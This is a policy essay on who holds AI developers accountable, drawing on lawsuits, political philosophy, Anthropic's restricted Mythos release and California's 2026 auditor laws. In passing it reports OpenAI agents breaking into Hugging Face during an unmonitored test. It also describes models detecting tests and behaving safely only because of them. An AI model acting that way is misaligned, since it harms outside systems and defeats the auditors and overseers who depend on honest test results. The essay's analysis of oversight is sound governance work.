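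Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, answers that the suit only asks the court to apply existing law, in a statement carried by the Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. The emissions case is also a poor match because Congress has given no federal agency the job of deciding which frontier models are safe to build. A judge who refuses to act may therefore be leaving that decision with the developers.

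Still, much depends on what the judge is asked to order. Courts routinely tell companies to stop a dangerous practice. California's request that OpenAI monitor every test, using a system it already has, seems well within a court's abilities, because it would need some technical evidence but no prediction about AI's long-term effects on society. The nonprofits' request for a freeze probably isn't. The judge would have to say what makes one model "more capable" than another, when a new model may be better at chemistry and worse at law. She would also have to weigh lost medical research against a risk of catastrophe that experts put anywhere from negligible to alarmingly high, and consider whether developers outside the case, including those in China, would carry on anyway. The parties' lawyers would choose most of the evidence she saw.

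Lawsuits have made national policy before, often by settlement. In 1998, 46 states settled with the largest tobacco companies, which agreed to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising. Congress had failed to pass a similar deal earlier that year.

Legislators can also take such disputes away from the courts. After dozens of cities sued gun makers, many of them for public nuisance, Congress passed a law in 2005 that ended most of those cases. It could similarly block lawsuits against AI developers, whether or not it set a safety standard in their place.

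## What accountability is, and when power lacks it

Judges, attorneys general and Congress can take decisions about dangerous AI away from the companies that build it. Whether that reduces unaccountable power or only moves it depends on what accountability means, and people use the word loosely. For example, companies often call themselves accountable after publishing long reports or apologizing.

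### Having to answer to someone

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William the Conqueror made England's landholders declare everything they owned, and his agents recorded it in the Domesday Book. People now expect their rulers to account to them instead.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a manager. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

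Bovens's definition of accountability includes the possibility of consequences, which some scholars would leave out. He keeps it because without it the actor is only handing over information. Consequences can be informal, such as a ruined career, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only expose bad conduct and leave parliament to act on it.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack nearly meets this definition. METR questioned OpenAI's account of its agents' motives and published its own judgment. The investigation falls short because OpenAI had invited METR and could have turned it away.

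A company can be open without being accountable. Anthropic publishes a "constitution", a set of principles it trains its Claude models to follow, but it can ignore readers who complain about a principle. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) objects that the company wrote these principles without democratic input, so the public has to trust it with political choices.

Accountability also differs from responsibility, control and liability. Whoever at OpenAI left the monitoring system off during the hacking tests is responsible for that, but the public doesn't know who it was and can't ask them why. Control means directing what someone else does. When a chatbot refuses to make a fake photograph of a celebrity, its developer controls what the user can do with it, but the user doesn't have to explain anything to anyone. Liability means having to pay. Under a strict liability law, a developer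 could pay every victim without ever saying what went wrong.

Even a forum with real powers may struggle to work out who should answer to it, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. At OpenAI, for example, different people handled the warning signs in May and in July. A forum can hold the whole organization to account, or its leader, or each person in proportion to what they did. California sued only OpenAI's organizations, while Florida also sued Altman. Suing a company is easier because nobody has to establish who did what, but the fine falls on shareholders, most of whom had no part in what happened.

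### The people who gave the power and the people it affects

A company can also be accountable to the wrong people. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes two models of accountability. In the delegation model, the people who entrusted an actor with power judge how the actor has used it. In the participation model, the people affected by the actor's decisions do the judging. The World Bank answers to the governments that fund it, while many of its critics think it should answer to the poor people its policies affect. The Bank's defenders and critics often have different models in mind when they argue about whether it is accountable.

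The managers of a frontier developer answer to its shareholders, who gave them their power. Grant and Keohane don't think this can replace accountability to outsiders, because shareholders have little reason to object when a firm profits at other people's expense. The trustees and charity directors who oversee Anthropic and OpenAI have broader goals, but the people a model endangers didn't choose them and can't remove them.

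Under the participation model, it is hard to decide who counts as affected. Grant and Keohane point out that a rule including everyone affected would give anybody who buys gasoline a say in OPEC's decisions. An AI model that can break into most of the world's computers affects nearly everybody. Eight billion people can't all question Anthropic directly, so they need representatives, such as legislators and attorneys general. But these representatives mostly answer to their own voters. For example, if an escaped AI agent shut down a hospital in Nairobi, the patients would have no vote in California.

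In both models, accountability comes after the decision. Grant and Keohane distinguish it from checks and balances, which can stop a decision from taking effect. A president's veto is a check on Congress, whereas impeachment holds the president to account. The difference is especially important for AI because nobody can take back a model's weights once a developer has published them. Fear of answering for a decision later may deter a reckless company but does little to restrain one that believes its model is safe.

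### Discretion

It is easier to hold people accountable when there is a standard to judge them by. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the example of a sergeant choosing men for a patrol. If his orders are to take his five most experienced men, he has to use judgment, because experience is hard to measure. Dworkin called this discretion in a weak sense, since the sergeant still has a standard to meet and can get it wrong. A sergeant told to take any five men has discretion in a strong sense, because no standard controls the choice.

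Dworkin also used the weak sense of "discretion" for officials who must apply a standard but whose decision nobody can overturn. For example, if a baseball umpire wrongly calls a runner out, the call stands.

A jury deciding whether a developer took reasonable care has weak discretion, but a developer choosing the danger thresholds for its own safety framework under California's SB 53 has discretion much closer to the strong kind, because the law doesn't set those thresholds. Other people can still call its choice foolish or selfish, just as they could if the sergeant picked the five men he disliked most. But they can't show that the choice broke a rule, so it is much harder for a court to intervene.

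### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him is still unfree, because only the master's own will keeps him from interfering. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's definition, on which one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere in the other's choices "with impunity and at will". Such power is arbitrary, meaning that the people under it cannot control it, however well its holder behaves.

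Pettit's view also implies that interference doesn't always make people less free. An alcoholic who asks a friend to lock up his drink has fewer options, but the friend doesn't dominate him, because he arranged it himself. Pettit's remedy for domination is "antipower", which means giving the weaker party some way to control the stronger one, such as a vote or a right to sue. Hamilton argues that social media users have very little antipower over the companies whose algorithms shape what they see and think.

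Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have defended a rival view, that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On this view, the kind master threatens his slave's freedom because masters often turn cruel. If this one almost certainly never would, the possibility would take away little freedom. Seth Lazar also prefers to focus on the risk of wrongful interference, and argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that removing every possibility of interference is neither achievable nor desirable. For example, a man isn't his neighbors' slave just because a large enough group of them could overpower him in his home.

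The philosopher Richard Arneson holds that people have a right to power if they use it well. His view suggests that Anthropic should make decisions about dangerous models if it would make them better than Congress would.

The critics are probably right that freedom can't require removing every possibility of abuse. But even someone who cares only about the risk of abuse has a good reason to want AI developers to answer questions. That risk depends on who runs a company, which can change quickly, as it did when Twitter got a new owner in 2022. Estimating the risk also takes information that only the company has.

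### What power is for, how it is used and who holds it

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) describes power over others as the ability to significantly affect their interests, options, beliefs or desires when they can't do the same in return. Such power is more worrying when those who hold it can affect each person more strongly, affect more areas of their lives, or affect more people.

Lazar applies three standards to power. Its holders must use it for good ends, they must follow proper procedures, and they must be the right people to hold it. His best example comes from the Covid pandemic, when health authorities wanted phone apps that could warn people who had been near an infected person. To work well on most phones, the apps needed a Bluetooth system that Apple and Google had designed. The companies chose a version that protected privacy but couldn't help officials tracing contacts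 by hand. That may have been the right choice, but Lazar thinks democratic governments should have made it.

Proper procedure and authority both require that the public can see they exist. Lazar imagines a town that secretly appoints 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of their names. When a constable orders a passerby to pick something up, the passerby can't tell whether the constable has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any. He thinks powerful institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the individuals they affect. They don't have to explain every decision, but they must be able to if the community asks.

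### Six questions to ask about a decision

These ideas can be combined into a short test:

1. Who decides?
2. Under what standard?
3. With what reasons given?
4. Before whom?
5. With what consequence?
6. Can the people affected start the process?

The last question comes from Pettit's concern about the kind master. If only an official can start the process, the people affected depend on that official's goodwill.

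American regulation of medical devices passes most of this test. A company that makes AI software for reading X-rays must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the software is safe and effective. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions and can recall a device, and Congress oversees the agency. Patients can't force a recall, but they can report harm to a public database. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates this system as the strongest type of accountability and contrasts it with COMPAS, a program that some American judges consult about how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A defendant can appeal the sentence, but the program's method is a trade secret, and its maker doesn't have to justify the program's errors before any regular forum.

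### Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use.

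This was a defensible choice. If Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone, criminals could have found the same flaws before anyone fixed them. If it had kept the model to itself, the flaws would have stayed open until a rival built something similar. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, faster than people could check and patch them. The company then added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. The main drawback was that everyone else who maintains software had to wait.

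It does much worse on the six questions:

| Question | Anthropic's decision in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who decided? | Anthropic |
| Under what standard? | None that required the restriction |
| With what reasons given? | Detailed ones, which it chose to publish |
| Before whom? | The press and public; it also talked to US officials, but didn't need their approval |
| With what consequence? | Gains or losses in reputation and business; a possible lawsuit if a careless release had injured someone |
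| Could those affected start the process? | Only by suing after an injury |

The second answer comes from a footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report of more than 240 pages on the model's abilities and risks. There the company explains that the restriction did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it applies to catastrophic risks. Anthropic could have sold the model to everyone without breaking that policy, so in Dworkin's terms it had strong discretion.

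Anthropic did best on giving reasons, and the report even describes reckless behavior by early versions of the model. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the company was late in publishing an analysis that its own policy required. Partners had in fact been using the model for weeks before the April announcement. But critics could do little except post about it unless California's attorney general took up the point under SB 53.

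The choice of partners raises a similar problem. Anthropic said in June that it looked for organizations whose software could cause a catastrophe if someone attacked it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The criterion is sensible, but Amazon and Google, two of the launch partners, are also major investors in Anthropic. Both probably belonged on any list because they run so much of the world's computing. Still, a smaller firm that suspected favoritism couldn't make Anthropic show that it had applied the criterion evenly.

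Reputation and the market may hold Anthropic partly to account. Grant and Keohane count both as forms of accountability, and find them strongest for companies with well-known brands. Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer, so a disastrous release would have hurt it badly. But customers who wanted the most powerful model might have rewarded a release, and the people most at risk, such as patients in a hospital with old software, mostly aren't Anthropic's customers.

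Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* called the company's choices reasonable but said no regulator could have demanded them, so people had reason to feel relieved but not protected. Arneson might answer that relief is enough when the decision was right, but most of the answers in the table would be the same if Anthropic had decided to sell Mythos to everyone. The public got a good result because of who happened to be deciding.

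That makes Anthropic look a lot like the kind master, although Pettit's definition of interference doesn't quite fit. It covers only more or less deliberate attempts to worsen someone's options, and a company that released Mythos too early wouldn't have been trying to hurt anyone. Lazar's account fits better because it includes the risks that powerful people impose on others.

Just Security's further claim that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model soon proved too strong. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic cut off all its customers in response, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the government feared users could get around the models' safeguards. Two weeks later the department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list. Axios'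 *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described the controls as part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime" and noted that the department's letter mentioned new standards without explaining them. The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). During those weeks the department could overrule Anthropic, but the people affected still had no way to start that process.

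Access is now somewhat fairer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply to use the latest version, and the public can use the same underlying model with added safeguards under the name Fable 5.2. An organization that Anthropic overlooked in April can now apply, but Anthropic still decides whether to accept it. In its April announcement, the company suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of security work. If that body could hear appeals from rejected applicants and overrule Anthropic, the company would have to justify its choices to someone else.

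## The argument that binding duties only move unaccountable power

When the Commerce Department overruled Anthropic in June 2026, the people whose safety was at stake gained no say. Some critics of AI regulation think that binding safety duties would usually work out this way. Their case has four premises:

1. Nobody can yet write precise safety rules for frontier AI.
2. Imprecise rules give discretion to whoever applies them.
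3. The people who apply the rules don't answer to the public for how they use that discretion.
4. Duties that only large firms can meet also strengthen those firms.

The conclusion is that binding duties do not reduce unaccountable power and only move it to new hands. This is the relocation argument.

### Howard's case against licensing

Jeremy Howard, a machine learning researcher, makes much of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. The white paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models and suggested that governments might license them.

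Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never help someone do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A law that demands such a guarantee forces developers to keep the full model inside the company and sell access to a restricted version. If AI becomes as powerful as its builders expect, the few people with the full model could become more powerful than any state, and everyone else who wants power will try to steal the model or get a job that gives them control of it.

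Howard thinks licensing would make this worse, because a new company would need permission to build anything as good as the leaders' models. "An undemocratic licensing board" would decide who could build the most powerful technology on the planet, and might become the most powerful group in the world. He thinks strict rules on development would be unnecessary if progress in AI stalls, but would concentrate power just when that is most dangerous if progress continues. He would rather regulate how people use AI, and let as many people as possible study and improve openly published models.

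Later events have weakened parts of Howard's argument. He wrote that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased. Howard could count a test as a kind of use, but then the user was the developer, and a rule aimed at customers wouldn't have applied. The division he feared between insiders with the best models and everyone else also came about without a licensing board, when Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos.

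Howard's argument is strongest against a law that forbids anyone to build or publish a model without permission. California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure and contains no such ban. Howard supports some disclosure rules, and he compares information about how a developer built its model to the nutrition label on food.

### Entrenched companies and weak states

Other critics worry more about the companies that regulation would protect than about the regulator. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents this fear in short stories. In one, a new law forbids training large models without a license. Useful open models disappear, everyone has to buy AI from the biggest companies, and those companies' profits double. In another, an agency meant to prevent catastrophes refuses computing power to a small safety research group but approves it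 for defense contractors, whose requests fit its forms. Chakravorti, in *What if Regulation Makes the AI Monopoly Worse?*, argues that regulators trying to protect the public in 2023 unintentionally made consolidation more likely.

Howard fears a regulator with too much power, while the legal theorist Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, expects states to have too little. He argues that democracies leave economic power alone by design, and quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who thought the American Constitution protected private property so strongly that voters were powerless against owners. When a democracy fails to hold a rich company to account, Veitch writes, that is "the democratic state working". He adds that the law can authorize arbitrary power as easily as restrain it. Until the 1990s, for example, English law let a man rape his wife without punishment.

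That example also counts against Veitch, because England ended the exemption without dismantling the rest of its legal system. He replies that controlling AI would mean giving up basic features of capitalist law, such as property rights. It is hard to see why, given that factory laws have limited what owners can do with their machines since the nineteenth century, and two attorneys general got OpenAI to accept a safety committee that can halt its releases. Veitch also points out that no law can deter an AI agent with the threat of prison, but California is suing the company that ran the agents, which does have something to lose.

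### Some rules are already precise

Premise 1, that nobody can write precise safety rules, is only partly true. A clerk can check whether an incident report arrived before the legal deadline, and anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. Bans on false statements need more judgment, because someone must decide what counts as materially misleading, but courts have long experience with that. A legislature could also require developers to monitor their agents during every test.

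Nobody can yet write a precise rule for when a model is too dangerous to train or release. A developer could meet every deadline, tell the truth and still release a catastrophic model.

Precise rules can also target the wrong danger. In another of the LessWrong stories, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities that the standard checks missed. Her manager orders her to work instead on the model's trouble recognizing people with facial tattoos, because regulations written before the latest breakthrough require a fix. SB 53 has a milder version of this problem, because the Hugging Face attack fell below its precise thresholds for a catastrophe.

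Legislators therefore need some vaguer rules to cover dangers that they can't describe in advance, and somebody has to interpret those.

### How much choice a vague rule leaves

A vague rule does give its interpreter some choice, as premise 2 states, but how much depends on the institutions around the rule. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) distinguishes a state's power to treat similar people differently from its power to choose which general laws to impose. Stable, public laws and independent courts limit the first power. Elections limit the second, as does people's freedom to challenge officials in court, in the press and on the streets.

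Courts can narrow a standard as vague as negligence law's "reasonable care". California's Supreme Court ruled on therapists' duties in the Tarasoff case, and four years later it limited the duty to warn in a case about a released offender. By then, a lawyer advising a therapist knew far more about the duty than they could have learned from the words "reasonable care". The judges had discretion in both cases, but they had to justify their rulings publicly, and lower courts had to follow those rulings.

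The Commerce Department gave no such public defense of the standards it applied to Anthropic. Veitch quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek's warning that the law can "legalise what to all intents and purposes remains arbitrary action". A statute would do this if it let an agency approve whichever models it considered safe without giving reasons or allowing appeals.

Pettit proposes a test for whether people have enough control over such decisions. If the state decides to build a prison near someone's house, she should have good reason to think that this was just tough luck, meaning that the state would have made the same decision even if no official had been hostile to her. A developer that lost its license could apply the same test. Without published criteria, written reasons and an appeal, it could only guess whether an official's hostility had affected the decision.

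Giving reasons and hearing appeals take time, though, and courts can't build up precedents if most cases settle. For the next few years, premise 2 will probably be truer of AI than of subjects that courts have dealt with for a century.

### Whether safety duties protect the largest companies

Premise 4 is easiest to test with numbers. Suppose complying with a safety law takes 50 employees who each cost $200,000 a year, or $10 million in total. That is 2 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold in the three state laws. For Anthropic, it is about 0.015 percent of annualized revenue as of the third quarter of 2026. Relative to revenue, the burden on the smaller company is more than 100 times heavier.

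Companies below the threshold owe little more than incident reports, and $10 million is small compared with the cost of competing at all. Howard estimated in 2023 that training GPT-4 may have cost OpenAI around $100 million. A company that can raise that much can probably afford a safety team. The EU's AI Act is harder on small developers because its duties for the most capable models apply regardless of the company's revenue.

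Other duties could do much more to keep out competitors. A small developer might not be able to afford compulsory insurance against catastrophes. If developers had to pay for harm done with models they had published, many would stop publishing them. But heavy duties like these may also do the most to restrain a reckless company, so legislators can't always restrain such companies without keeping out competitors.

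Safety law may not be the main cause of concentration. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, trace it to the structure of the technology. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, answer that training the world's best model is very expensive, but training an equally good one six months later is cheap, citing OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 as an example. They also think having the most users has become less of an advantage, because models now improve mainly by practicing on hard problems in virtual environments that engineers build.

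If Narechania and Sitaraman are right, dropping safety duties wouldn't restore competition. Today's fairly light duties also shouldn't stop a rival six months behind, if Goldstein and Salib are right. But a license that took newcomers a year longer to get than it takes established companies would triple that gap. Cheap imitation also weakens the case for exempting small companies, because one of them could soon match the capabilities of a model that worried people six months earlier.

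Legislators who fear a monopoly can fight it without weakening safety law. The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* recommends publicly run cloud computing and rules that make it easier to switch between companies. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, argues that regulating AI companies becomes more important if a few of them are likely to dominate.

Premise 4 also blurs the difference between power over competitors and power over the public. A safety law might increase OpenAI's market share while ending its freedom to run dangerous tests unmonitored. The extra share supports the relocation argument only if it makes OpenAI harder to control. That could happen if, as Veitch expects, AI companies become too important for governments to let them fail, like the banks in 2008.

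### Whether power has a fixed total

Suppose that all four premises are true. The conclusion still doesn't follow unless the power that developers lose reappears in full somewhere else.

Read (2012), in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, finds this assumption in ancient Javanese culture, which held that the universe contains a constant amount of power, and in modern theories of international relations. Read thinks the assumption can't explain relationships that mix conflict with cooperation, such as democratic politics. He discusses the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, on which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. That definition doesn't require B to lose. For example, a good teacher uses her power over her pupils in ways that leave them able to do more.

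Power can also disappear. Even Thomas Hobbes, who often described power as an advantage over rivals, wrote that "equal powers opposed, destroy one another". Suppose a developer needs an agency's agreement to release a model. The developer has lost the power to release the model alone, but the agency hasn't gained it, because it has no model to release. However, either can now block the release. That protects people the model might endanger, but people who would benefit from it now depend on two organizations instead of one.

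Suppose the developer and the agency each wrongly approve one dangerous model in ten and wrongly reject one safe model in ten, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve a release, only one dangerous model in a hundred will get through, but the public will lose 19 safe models in a hundred instead of 10. That trade is worth making for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but not for a slightly better chatbot. The added safety depends on the agency doing its own tests, since an agency that relies on the developer's tests will repeat the developer's mistakes.

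The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that domination is generally thought to come in degrees. So even if a new law gives an agency some arbitrary power, there may be less arbitrary power overall than when the developer decided alone.

### Dividing power among rivals

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, doubts that dividing power can free anyone from domination as Pettit defines it. He imagines a slave with three kind masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave by himself, but any two together are. Simpson argues that the slave is still unfree on Pettit's definition, because the masters could change their minds. He adds that citizens strong enough to resist their government could also oppress any one of their neighbors. If he is right, anyone given enough power to protect the public could also use it to dominate the public.

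Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that to act together, people need not only strength but also the knowledge that the others are willing and a plan that everyone expects to follow. They describe a woman who jogs through a park near many people's homes. Any two residents could overpower her, but two strangers who wanted to would have trouble finding each other without revealing their intentions, so the residents don't dominate her. White customers in a Southern café a century ago did dominate a Black visitor, because they all knew the others would help throw him out.

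Dividing power over AI among several overseers makes them restrain each other only if they can't readily act together. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the two boards can easily coordinate. The attorneys general of California and Florida belong to different parties and answer to different voters, so they would find that much harder.

Pettit also argues that being able to prevent harm doesn't equip a guard to cause it. Drivers can avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules don't give them a plan for attacking cyclists. Similarly, a court that can overturn an agency's decision can't train a model or start its own investigation. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that anyone who can check the state can also hurt people by lifting the check. Pettit answers that millions of citizens have no plan for lifting a check together.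 His answer works for voters, but an attorney general can lift a check alone by deciding not to sue.

Balancing regulators against companies won't be enough by itself. MacRae argues in *Does domination require unequal power?* that equals can't dominate each other. If so, OpenAI couldn't dominate an agency as strong as itself, but both would still be far stronger than a patient in a hospital that their decisions put at risk. The patient needs a way to use the rivalry between them, such as the right to complain to one about the other.

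Some ways of dividing power are worse than leaving it in one place. If five developers with equally dangerous models each have an independent one in ten chance of releasing theirs carelessly, the chance that at least one does so is 41 percent. Howard's plan to publish the best models would greatly increase the number of people who could act alone. He replies that most of them would use AI to create and protect. That is plausible for software flaws, which defenders can fix, but much less reassuring for biological weapons.

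### The regress of guardians

If regulators watch developers, somebody has to watch the regulators, and somebody else has to watch whoever does that. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem with a joke about husbands who hire guards for their wives and then can't trust the guards. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took it up in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), where he observed that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

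Hurwicz thought that a few honest people in powerful positions, whom he called intervenors, could keep the guards below them honest. Where officials are elected, voters can act as the top guardians, even though they are also the people the guards at the bottom are supposed to protect. Three guards are also enough if they watch one another in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2.

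The guards don't have to be selfless, either. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and shared them with their supervisors, who in turn shared them with their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials broke up the scheme with a sting operation, which also advanced their careers. The example suggests that ambition can lead guards to enforce the rules, but it also shows that a chain of guards can spread corruption instead of stopping it.

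The circle works only if being watched makes the guards behave, and in AI the people watching often can't see enough. California's voters can remove an attorney general who ignores dangerous incidents, but SB 53 keeps companies' incident reports confidential, so voters may never learn about the incidents. A legislature could help by requiring the reports to be published after a delay, with trade secrets and security details removed.

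### When many checks leave nobody responsible

Some people conclude that AI needs many overseers, none of them very powerful. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) calls for layers of independent boards, watchdog groups, university laboratories and users' councils. It cites Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, as an imperfect model. The author, a founding member of the board, admits that Meta chose many of the first members, is still the only funder and doesn't have to follow the board's recommendations. But the board's rulings on particular cases are binding, and Meta restored an anti-scam video posted by Taiwanese authorities after the board overruled its removal.

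When there are many overseers, each may leave the work to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talked over an intercom with someone who seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening.

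Suppose one inspector working alone catches half of a developer's violations. Three equally careful inspectors whose mistakes are independent would catch about 88 percent. But if each relaxes because the others are there, and catches only 20 percent, the three together would catch about 49 percent. The public would be slightly worse off than with one inspector, and each inspector could blame the other two.

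The best remedy is to give each overseer its own job and require someone to respond to its findings. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but can't order changes. However, the Secretary of Transportation must respond in writing within 90 days to any recommendations the board makes to the department. If another plane crashes for a reason the board warned about, the public can find out who decided not to act. METR published a detailed investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but no official had to respond to it.

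### What premise 3 would have to show

That leaves premise 3, that the people who apply the rules don't answer to the public. This is a factual claim, and a critic would have to support it separately for agencies, attorneys general, judges, juries and auditors, because they answer to different people in different ways.

The evidence should show who appoints the people who enforce the duties, who can remove them, whether they must publish their reasons, and whether anyone can appeal. It should also show how often appeals have changed their decisions in practice, whether anyone has lost a job, a license or money after a bad decision, and whether the people affected have ever managed to start a review themselves. If nobody has used a power to remove an official for 30 years, the officials may have behaved well, or nobody may have been checking what they did.

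Critics who say that binding duties only move unaccountable power need to compare the people who gain it with the developers. An auditor who misses serious problems and rarely suffers for it may still answer to more people than a company that writes and grades its own tests and decides what to publish.

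## Auditors as the new holders of judgment

Auditors have a weaker link to voters than anyone else who might judge an AI developer. Nobody elects them, and the company they examine usually pays them. Yet lawmakers repeatedly turned to them in 2026. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, the signers of the White House Accord agreed to hire outside auditors, and California passed two laws on who may do this work.

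Private auditors are attractive partly for practical reasons. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and a state agency would struggle to match the salaries developers offer them. A private auditor can pay more and change its methods without waiting for a new regulation. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the California laws, also argued that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

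An accountant who checks a company's books can rely on detailed rules that the profession has built up over many decades, but an AI auditor has far less to go on. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Suppose an auditor spends two weeks trying to get a model to break out of a closed environment, and it never does. The model may be unable to, the auditor may have tried the wrong things, or the model may have detected the test and behaved safely because of it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes this last possibility as a growing problem, and adds that outside testers sometimes get days with a model instead of weeks. Lawmakers are giving auditors the job of judging whether such a result is reassuring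 enough.

### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 covers audits of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Registration is mainly disclosure. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor submits its contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words and an account of its procedures. The agency then publishes these with a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditor.

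The act's independence rules are stricter. An auditor can't examine a company in which it has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment, though a reasonable fee doesn't count. It also can't review its own earlier work or assign anyone who helped run the audited system for the company in the past 12 months. Its staff can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, but they can start working there the day after the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait a year.

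The auditor must report the scope and results of the audit, suggest fixes where appropriate, and state whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor must also disclose what they could not assess and any important gaps in their access. This last requirement may be the most useful, because an auditor who had only three days with a model would have to report that. But the report goes to the company, and the act doesn't require anyone to show it to the state or the public. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general demand an unredacted copy, according to LegiPlex.

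SB 813 adds a higher tier, the independent verification organization, which the agency can designate if an auditor has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so much of the standard will come from the auditors. The agency must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. A designated organization may take market-rate fees from the developer it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. It must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it doesn't have to report its findings.

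Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, although some headlines said otherwise. The main incentive to get one is legal. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a company's audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A law firm writing on Mondaq considers this a possible mitigating factor and advises companies to make a deliberate, documented decision about whether to get one. A good report could help a developer show that it took care, but a bad one could help the plaintiff, so the developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason not to ask for an audit.

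### The governor's order

On September 18, after the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. It now has until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for verification organizations and until December 1, 2027, to set up the registry (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, 2026). In the same order, Newsom asked experts whether the state should require frontier developers to have a verification organization on site and have one verify their safety frameworks and risk reports (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026).

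An on-site verifier could notice things that a yearly visitor would miss, such as a monitoring system that nobody had switched on. It might also grow too friendly with the people it watches. American bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and rotate those examiners partly for this reason.

The experts' recommendations came out on November 18. They want the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They also want the state to license verification organizations and consider assigning them to developers instead of letting developers choose. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under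 soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that developers keep working with them.

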